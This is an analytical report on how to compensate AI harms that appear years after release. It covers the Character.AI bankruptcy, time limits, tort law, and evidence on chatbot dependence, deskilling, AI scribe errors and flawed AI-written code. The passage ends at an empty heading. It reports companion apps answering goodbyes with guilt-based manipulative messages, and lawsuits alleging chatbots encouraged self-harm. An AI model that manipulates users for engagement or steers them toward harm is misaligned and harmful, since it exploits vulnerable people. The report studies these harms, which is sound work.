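# Paying for AI Harms That Appear Years After Release

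## Why harms that appear late are hard to compensate

A delayed-onset harm becomes noticeable long after the act or product that caused it. Asbestos is the standard example. Workers breathed in the fibres in shipyards and on building sites, felt nothing at the time, and developed cancer decades later. Doctors and lawyers call the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm its latency. During that time, the people who will need compensation do not know they will, and the company that will owe it has little reason to put money aside.

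Products built on artificial intelligence (AI) may cause harms that appear late, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, skills lost because software does the work, errors that spread through medical or financial records, and security flaws that an AI coding tool leaves in a program. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and some may turn out to be rare. But where they do occur, some victims will come forward after the product, and perhaps its developer (the company that built and released the AI model), has disappeared.

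Calhoun and Hiller, who studied the American asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, called injuries that appear late "insidious" and gave four reasons why their causes stay obscure. The injury takes years to show, and only some of the exposed people suffer it. It often amounts to a higher risk of an illness that also has other causes. The injured people live far apart, so none of them sees a pattern. Depression in adults who spent their teens talking to a chatbot could meet all four conditions.

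### From release to payment

A late harm passes through six steps: release of the product, exposure, onset of the harm, discovery, claim and payment. Exposure, onset and discovery happen almost at once in a car crash, but years can separate them in a late harm, and each gap leaves time for something to prevent payment.

Much of this sequence has happened with Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI characters. Several families sued over the suicide or self-harm of teenagers who used the app (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Its maker, Character Technologies, then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after what it described to the court as a "4-year lifespan as an active platform" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The app had more than 21 million US accounts at the time, over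 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to figures from California's attorney general (reported in Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

Those families noticed the harm early. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. In a hypothetical case of late harm, a girl who was 14 in 2023 talked to the app every day for two years. In 2033, when she is 24, a psychologist traces a lasting difficulty to those conversations. The company's dates in this example are real.

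Her main evidence would be her chats and any risk score that Character.AI had assigned to her, since the score could show what the company knew. In December 2026 the company announced a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the accounts and data of users under 18 do not go to the buyer. There are good privacy reasons for this, and 42 attorneys general had objected to any sale of the chats. But the girl is 17 at the time of the sale, so her records stay with a company that has sold its business, and someone would have to preserve them for seven more years. She could export them herself, as *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) reminded users, but in 2026 she has no symptoms and therefore no reason to.

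Discovering a harm also depends on other people noticing the same thing. Doctors linked asbestos to disease by comparing many patients. For AI, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that no system yet tracks harms, so every count of reports is a minimum. Without such a system, the psychologist of 2033 may have only her own patients to compare.

A harm that appears late may also fall outside the limitation period, the time a claimant has to sue. The World Health Organization (2023) gives three or six years as typical in common-law countries (where law rests largely on judges' past decisions), while illness from smoking often appears more than 20 years after exposure. Courts have rejected a significant number of smokers' claims as too late. If three years ran from the girl's last use of the app in 2025, her time would end in 2028. Many US states pause the period until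 a child turns 18, which would give her until 2030, still three years short. She would need a rule that starts the period when a victim discovers the harm, or should have discovered it. Even under that rule, her claim may be barred by a repose period, a final cut-off that runs from the sale or release of a product whether or not any harm has appeared. Nearly all US states have some statute of this type, according to *Long Overdue Demise of Statutes of Repose* (2017).

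AI developers already use time limits as a defence. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that a three-year limit barred a group of authors' amended copyright claims. Copyright law is very different from personal injury law, but a time-limit defence works the same way in both.

Even if the girl files in time, it may be unclear whom she can sue. Character Technologies filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. The buyer would get the app without the old debts. Bankruptcy law is contested on whether a court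 order approving such a sale can bind people who did not yet know of any injury, so she would have to litigate that question.

The money may also be gone. The winning bids totalled a little over $52 million, with more than $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence to the company's technology and certain other assets. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. The company entered bankruptcy with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so little would be left for claims not yet made. Timing mattered for the families who sued early. Megan Garcia, who filed in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, had a settlement in principle by January 2026. A referee approved individual settlements with claimants on 11 October 2026, one day before the bankruptcy filing.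 The terms are not on the docket.

Insurance could fill the gap, but only if the right policy exists. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens in the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so one that lapsed in 2026 would pay the girl nothing. Even if the company survives, its insurer can exclude chatbots at the next renewal. Insurance terms for AI are still new. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes major insurers as piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements.

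The law can change before a harm appears. The High Court of Australia heard the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at work between 1974 and 1977. A 1987 statute abolished negligence claims for workplace injuries in his territory, so he could sue only if his claim had legally arisen before then, long before anyone knew he was ill.

Even a claimant who overcomes all these obstacles may face a long wait, because several years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The European Environment Agency cites the mercury poisoning at Minamata Bay in Japan as an extreme example of delayed compensation, and observes that victims have often struggled to get prompt and fair payment even where someone had warned of the danger.

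### What remains to decide after release

Once a late harm appears, arguing over whether the developer should have released the product does not help the people already hurt. A developer can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, which protects people who have not used it yet but cannot undo earlier conversations.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such "open-weight" models, notes that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get round their built-in safeguards through further training. Exposure may therefore continue for years after the developer has lost interest or closed. The questions of who pays, from what money, and how much remain open.

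### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them for compensation, applies to AI developers by default. Its rules differ mainly in what the victim has to prove about the developer's conduct or product.

Under negligence law, a developer pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts judge reasonable care from precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry standards. Delay makes this harder, because a court in 2033 would have to reconstruct what a careful chatbot company did in 2023, when there were few standards to consult.

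Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the maker was careless. US courts apply one form of it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they rarely expand the list. They also typically refuse to apply this form to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. This limit makes it harder to hold developers strictly liable in this way for late harm, especially harm from published weights, which leave the developer's control on the day of release.

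Product liability, the body of rules on defective products, mixes strict standards with ones that resemble negligence, although people often describe it as strict. The mix varies from state to state, and whether it covers software is unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer was no, except for software inside a physical product. A year later, in Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida held that the Character.AI app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as an alleged lack of age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The case settled before trial, so the ruling shows little beyond what one judge would allow to proceed.

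All these rules also require the victim to show that the product caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expresses doubt that existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Responsibility is also spread across developers, firms that build applications on their models, deployers (businesses or public bodies that use a model in their own products or work), and users.

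### Repairing the loss and deterring the careless

Compensation is meant to repair the victim's loss as far as money can, and the prospect of paying it is meant to give companies a reason to be careful. A single payment can achieve both aims when it follows soon after the harm, but not when it comes decades later.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a release will cause a loss of $1 million, payable in 25 years, and that the developer discounts future money at 8% a year. The payment then weighs on today's decision as

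$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{1.08^{25}} \approx \$146{,}000.$$

If the developer also thinks there is only a 30% chance that the victim will prove her case and find the company still able to pay, the figure falls to about $44,000. A $100,000 precaution that prevents the whole loss would be well worth it for society, but this developer would expect to lose money by taking it. The rates are illustrative, but any plausible ones push in the same direction. The people who made the decision will probably have left by the time the company has to pay, and many of the shareholders who bear the cost will have bought their shares after the decision was made. The payment can still cover the victim's loss in full, but it comes too late to deter the developer.

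Deterrence works better if the developer pays, or at least commits money, at release. But nobody knows at that point how large the loss will be or who will suffer it. A charge that is too low won't fully compensate later victims, while one that is too high discourages useful products, a danger that van der Merwe and colleagues also see in strict liability.

Other arrangements serve either deterrence or compensation, but not both. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to recorded AI incidents, separates compensation, which goes to the people harmed, from financial penalties, which generally go to regulators. A fine may therefore deter harm and still leave the victim with nothing. A tax-funded scheme may compensate the victim without deterring harm, and Tran asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technological risk when the technology does not clearly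 produce a public good.

Victims' interests also conflict. Future claimants are people whom a product has already exposed but who have not yet fallen ill or noticed a loss. If the first claimants collect in full and the company collapses, the later ones get nothing. Calhoun and Hiller described Johns-Manville as powerful enough to postpone liability and sometimes escape it, but also as a potential source of money for people who had yet to fall ill. They rejected the charge that its bankruptcy reorganisation was a travesty of justice.

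### Late harm and sudden catastrophe

Most writing about AI liability concerns sudden catastrophes rather than harms that appear late. For example, an AI system might help to cause a cyberattack or an epidemic that kills thousands of people. Such harms are hard to compensate because they are so large. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a court can extract no more from a company than the company has, so the threat of damages stops deterring harms beyond that amount. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award.

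Delay makes late harms hard to compensate, even when each loss is modest. The developer could perhaps have paid for all of them on the day of release, but it becomes judgment-proof as it spends its money, sells its assets or closes. After a catastrophe, everyone knows that something has happened and the claims arrive more or less together, whereas claims for late harm from one period of activity keep arriving for years. Insurers call this a long tail, and whoever holds the money has to guess how many claims are still to come. A rule that only makes developers insure against enormous losses could leave the problem of late harm untouched.

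Late harms also differ from one another. Tran adopts a scheme from Louis W. Pauly that sorts risks by their complexity and by the time needed to respond to them. Private insurance has coped best with simple risks, where the victims are identifiable and the losses countable, and badly with slow, diffuse ones such as environmental degradation. A security flaw that remains in a hospital's software for six years is slow but fairly simple, because once thieves exploit it there is an identifiable victim and a countable loss. A gradual loss of skill across a whole profession is slow and diffuse, and it is not obvious who would file a claim.

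Other industries have had to pay for late harm for decades, mainly through four instruments. Asbestos bankruptcy trusts take over money and other assets from the failed company and use them to pay present and future claimants. Compensation funds pay people who meet fixed criteria, usually without making them prove in court that anyone was careless. Long-tail liability insurers collect premiums during the risky activity and pay claims that may arrive many years later. Bonds and other forms of financial assurance require a company to prove in advance that money will be available to meet a later obligation.

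## AI harms that may take years to appear

All four instruments depend on an estimate of how much harm will occur and when. Estimates for asbestos can draw on decades of medical records, but there is much less evidence for chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even its first users have had only about four years to develop a delayed-onset harm, and the main experiments on chatbot users lasted about a month. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists and roughly how strong it is at the start, but any figure for the harm in 2035 is an extrapolation.

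### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Researchers measure emotional dependence on a chatbot by asking people how distressed they feel without it and how much they need it. That distress would show up early, but a later harm would come from losing what the chatbot replaces. A teenager may find a chatbot easier than making friends because it is available at any hour and needs nothing in return, and the harm from missing those years of friendship may become clear only in adulthood. App design can add to the problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, that increased engagement.

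In the best-known experiment, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it than lighter users, and they socialised less with other people. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

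However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study also cannot show what a month without it would have done. The randomised part of the study gave milder results. Participants assigned to either voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to text, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. Dependence was low to begin with, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

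A later British experiment randomised how strongly the chatbot encouraged friendship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

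In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They enjoyed the chatbot less while becoming more attached to it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues link to how dependence develops. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. The 6-point difference is modest, though, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

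Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warmer than unmodified Llama. Most of the participants who had previously turned to AI for company or support had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. If dependence turns out to cause lasting harm, companies that make general-purpose assistants may therefore face claims, as well as those that sell companion apps.

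The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy users in the first survey tended to be heavy users in the second. In the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues found that early chatbot use was linked to lower well-being through later use, but the link was small. Its standardised size was about 0.03, meaning that a large difference in early use went with a barely noticeable difference in well-being. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. Later use, social contact and later well-being were also measured in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to use chatbots rather than the reverse. The study offers only weak evidence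 about the people most at risk, because 63% of the original participants did not return and heavy users were more likely to be missing.

Some evidence points the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

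To apply these results to the hypothetical girl who used Character.AI at 14 and learned of a lasting difficulty at 24, one has to make the large assumptions that the effects persist and grow over years of use and that teenagers react at least as strongly as adults. It is plausible that the month-long effects would grow, but also that they would fade once a person stops using the app. A fund that had to set its contributions in 2026 would have little basis for choosing between these outcomes.

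### Skills that people lose or never learn

When software does part of a person's job, that person gets less of the practice that keeps them good at it. Their loss of skill may stay hidden for as long as the software works. It appears when the software is unavailable or wrong, and it may hurt someone else, such as a patient.

Colonoscopy is the clearest example. A doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over years. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who get used to the marks may search the rest of the image less thoroughly, and one laboratory study found that their eyes moved less when the tool was on.

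*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so a lack of training can't explain the fall.

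The statistical margin for the fall in detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall may have other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Busier doctors may have been less thorough. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects how much they find. The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but it included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

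A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors became worse at detecting polyps after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after the centres removed it. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

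The Polish result corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. For experienced doctors in Norway, the plausible range was 0.76 to 1.12, which includes a modest loss of skill but not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, the studies counted different things and tested the doctors at different times. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The best follow-up so far has not confirmed the Polish result, and *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill.

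Even if the Polish result is right, AI may help patients as a group. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. If exposure to AI also lowered the detection rate by 6 points whenever the tool was off, a hospital would still find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But a patient whose adenoma was missed on a day without AI would not benefit from the gain to others, and compensation has to deal with such losses.

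Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The session lasted about an hour.

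The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. InfoQ (2026) reported averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The difference was substantial by either measure, and it was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

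Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. Shen and Tamkin studied only one hour of work with one library. They did not show that experienced programmers forget how to program, or that the AI group could not have caught up the following week.

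Larger experiments found a similar effect on simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people in three experiments. In the first, people worked on fraction problems with or without an AI assistant for about ten minutes, and then everyone tried three more alone. Those who had used AI got 57% right, against 74% for the others. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this flaw, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people gave up was not.

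The people who asked for direct answers again did worst, at 65%. Those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports a compatible finding among competitive programmers who reached a major contest that prohibits AI. Those whose practice had shifted towards AI-like patterns tended to do better in the contest. But programmers who had let AI replace their practice may never have qualified, so the finding covers people who had already shown they could work alone.

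Researchers can't estimate the harm from ten years of AI use by multiplying an effect measured over ten minutes. Practice might restore the skill quickly, and some skills may stop mattering as the tools improve. The case for concern is strongest for people who must still catch the tool's mistakes, such as doctors and the programmers responsible for hospital software. Researchers will also have fewer non-users for comparison. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of participants used AI where they had been told not to. By 2035, researchers may struggle to find a profession, or even a control group, that works without it.

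### Errors in medical and scientific records

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. It can leave out, misinterpret or invent details. *Beyond human ears* cites invented content rates of around 1–3%, though the figure depends heavily on what researchers count. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe got 46 of 2,160 items (about 2%) wrong in a test on simulated medication histories. One error was recording a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

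Plausible AI errors are more dangerous than obvious ones because they are harder to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes one of each from a Dutch cardiology clinic. The obvious error changed the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. The plausible one was the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which appeared in a heart specialist's draft after the patient had described their cancer treatment.

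Doctors are supposed to correct an AI scribe's draft note before they sign it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors who tried one tool considered it safe as long as someone checked every note. Invented details and omissions occurred infrequently. Other research suggests that omissions are the most common error, and they are probably also the hardest to notice, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

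Formal checks usually cover only a sample. In the pilot described by *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and evaluated 356 of them for errors. That is enough to estimate an error rate, but it doesn't reveal which of the other 7,189 notes contain a mistake. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites one organisation that used AI scribes in more than 300,000 appointments in ten weeks. If 1% of the resulting drafts contained an invented item, about 3,000 drafts would have one before doctors made any corrections.

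A false entry in a medical record can cause harm later, when someone relies on it. A doctor who reads "no known allergies" two years afterwards has little reason to doubt it, and may repeat it in a new note or a referral letter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* shows how false entries can get into notes. Researchers staged appointments in which an interpreter made 20 deliberate or scripted errors, and two commercial scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes. When the interpreter mistranslated the patient, the scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors. They did better with the doctor's words, perhaps because they could use the original English. The finished notes give a later reader no sign of the interpreter's errors.

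These studies examined newly written notes and did not follow wrong entries through years of treatment, so the number of patients such entries will eventually injure is unknown. Many errors will never matter, and patients will correct others at their next visit. Human note-takers also make mistakes, so AI adds only the harm beyond what their mistakes would have caused.

Invented references in scientific papers are easier to count because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with such a reference is still small, but it grew roughly tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

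Specialists in language technology also publish papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found such references in nearly 300 papers, most of them from 2025, at three of the field's leading conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of references to works that do not exist get past the moderators of arXiv, a large site where researchers post papers, though those moderators do not set out to check references. The invented works then enter bibliographic databases that researchers and AI systems treat as reliable. Someone who finds a reference there may cite it without looking for the work itself, and each new citation makes the work look more genuine.

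Courts have a stronger check because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, opposing lawyers could not find several cited decisions, which ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. No one has a similar reason to check an ordinary medical note. A fake reference usually wastes a reader's time rather than injuring anyone, so the science figures are mainly useful for measuring how easily AI errors enter permanent records and spread.

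### Security flaws in AI-written code

A program can contain a security flaw for years and still work normally. For instance, it might accept a specially written message that gives a stranger access to a hospital's files. The flaw causes no harm until someone finds and exploits it.

AI coding tools could increase the number of such flaws because they let people produce more code and may weaken the checks on it. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which people programmed with an AI assistant, and found that developers often asked the assistant to explain, test and review code it had written. An assistant that misses a danger when writing code may well miss it again when reviewing that code.

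In a survey of programmers reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge, and only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted such code without changes. Building software with AI may also make it harder to repair later. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people built software with AI and then had to maintain it without AI. Those who had unrestricted access to AI while building failed the maintenance task 77% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had more structured help.

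These figures concern understanding and maintenance. They do not show that AI-written code has more security flaws than human-written code. To test that, researchers would have to give people and AI tools the same jobs, with the same amount of review, and count the flaws in the results. A result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. The total number of flaws also depends on how much code is written. If a company produces three times as much code with a third fewer flaws per line, it has twice as many flaws.

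Flaws in human-written code can go unnoticed for years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, entered the code in 2013 and became public in December 2021. Shellshock was in a common Unix program for about 25 years before its discovery in 2014. Both are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they don't show how long a typical flaw lasts. AI coding assistants came into wide use only in the early 2020s, so even a flaw from their first years would be newer than either of these was when it was discovered.

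AI may also shorten the time it takes to find flaws in software. Anthropic has reported that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Much of that software predates AI coding tools, and many people had already searched it for flaws. There is no obvious reason why newer AI-written code would escape the same kind of search.

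This would change the timing of claims. As an invented example, suppose that people find 10% of the remaining flaws in a body of code each year. The discoveries would arrive gradually, and about 35% of the flaws would still be hidden after ten years. If a new model instead searched the code in the third year and found 80% of what was left, about 65% of all the original flaws would come to light that year. Work that would have been spread over many years, and perhaps losses too, could then arrive all at once.

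Whether discovering a flaw prevents harm depends on who finds it first and how quickly the software's owners react. A software maker can repair the flaw before anyone is hurt, but an attacker with a similar model can exploit it. Even a published repair carries some risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and then target everyone who has not yet installed it. A small clinic running an old program may have nobody to make the repair, particularly if the program's maker has closed.

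### Harm in people and defects in files

Some late harms from AI, such as dependence and lost skills, are changes in people, while others, such as false records and security flaws, sit in files and may not have injured anyone yet. The difference is much like that between asbestos in someone's lungs and asbestos in a ceiling. Asbestos in a ceiling is a building defect that a contractor can remove before anyone breathes it in, but no one can take the fibres back out of the lungs, where they may start a disease.

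When AI introduces a defect into a file, money is most useful if spent early on finding and repairing it. Hospitals, publishers and software owners would pay for this first, whether or not the law lets them recover the cost from an AI developer. An arrangement that pays only after an injury would miss the cheapest opportunity to act. An error in a patient's allergy record, for example, might take a few minutes to correct before it can cause an allergic reaction.

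Some files are much easier to repair than others. A database search can expose an invented reference, and a better model can search old code for flaws. But a false sentence in a medical note may look like a true one, and if nobody kept a recording of the appointment, the patient may be the only person able to spot it. Correcting the original also leaves any copies unchanged, so a hospital would need to know where the note had gone. That is much easier to record at the time than to reconstruct ten years later.

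Harm to people is harder to repair early. Searching a company's files won't show which teenagers will struggle at 24, so money for them may have to remain available for decades. The harm may not be permanent, though. If the Norwegian doctors are typical, a lost skill may return after the tool is gone, and treatment or retraining may help in other cases. Paying for treatment or retraining early could do more good than paying a larger sum after the damage has become lasting.

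A defective file can harm people once someone acts on it. A security flaw becomes a personal loss when a thief uses it to publish a patient's records, and repairing the software afterwards will not make them private again. A doctor's loss of skill can also harm patients. If a doctor misses an adenoma, the hospital could still call the patient back and remove it before it turns into cancer. But the hospital would need to know which examinations to repeat and have the money to repeat them, when most of those patients feel well.

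## What can be claimed, against whom and until when

Someone harmed by an AI system years after its release can win compensation only if the law recognises that kind of loss, the defendant is legally responsible for it, and they sue before the time limit expires. A claim can fail on any of these points even if the harm is real and serious.

Europe is about to change its rules on what can be claimed, against whom and until when. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes companies strictly liable to individuals for harm from defective products. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). A later correction added products placed on the market on that day, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey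 by the law firm Reed Smith. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. In the United States, most of the rules come from state law.

### Losses the law recognises

Bodily injury is the simplest loss to claim, and courts have long experience valuing it. Several US suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allege such injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive.

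Psychiatric injury is harder to claim for, because courts have to separate illness from unhappiness. The EU directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Depression would qualify, but the loneliness that researchers measured in heavy ChatGPT users after a month probably would not. The hypothetical girl who used Character.AI at 14 would therefore need a diagnosis, since "a lasting difficulty" is too vague. US courts have traditionally been wary of emotional harm without physical injury, though the rules vary by state. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit that at least starts from a recognised illness. The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

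The directive also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work. It removes the €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). It also newly covers destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of restoring the files. A victim who can restore them from a backup at no cost has lost nothing. Data that someone uses for work does not count, even if they also use it privately. A family could claim for photographs that a faulty AI program deleted, but a hospital could not claim for corrupted patient records. Leaks fall under data protection law, so a patient whose records a thief publishes would have to claim under that law instead.

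Purely financial loss is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, and courts rarely award compensation for it outside a contract. One reason is the number of possible claimants. If a flaw in AI-written code shuts down a hospital's payment system for a week, the hospital loses revenue, its suppliers get their money late, the suppliers' staff lose overtime, and the losses keep spreading with no obvious end. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Another reason is that businesses can protect themselves against financial losses through contracts and insurance, while people who get hurt can rarely protect themselves this way.

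The directive follows this tradition. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as purchases, on a user's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay for injuries the agent causes but not for money a client loses. The bank JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from its own agent.

A lost skill fits these categories badly. A surgeon who injures a hand in an accident can claim lost earnings because the loss follows from a bodily injury. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas after relying on AI has no injury or diagnosis, so any lost earnings are a purely financial loss. A trainee who never acquired the skill also has no earlier level of ability to use as a comparison. The patient whose adenoma the doctor missed does have a bodily injury, but would probably sue the hospital. Most valid claims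 over deskilling may therefore come from people who never used the AI tool.

### Developers, deployers and component makers

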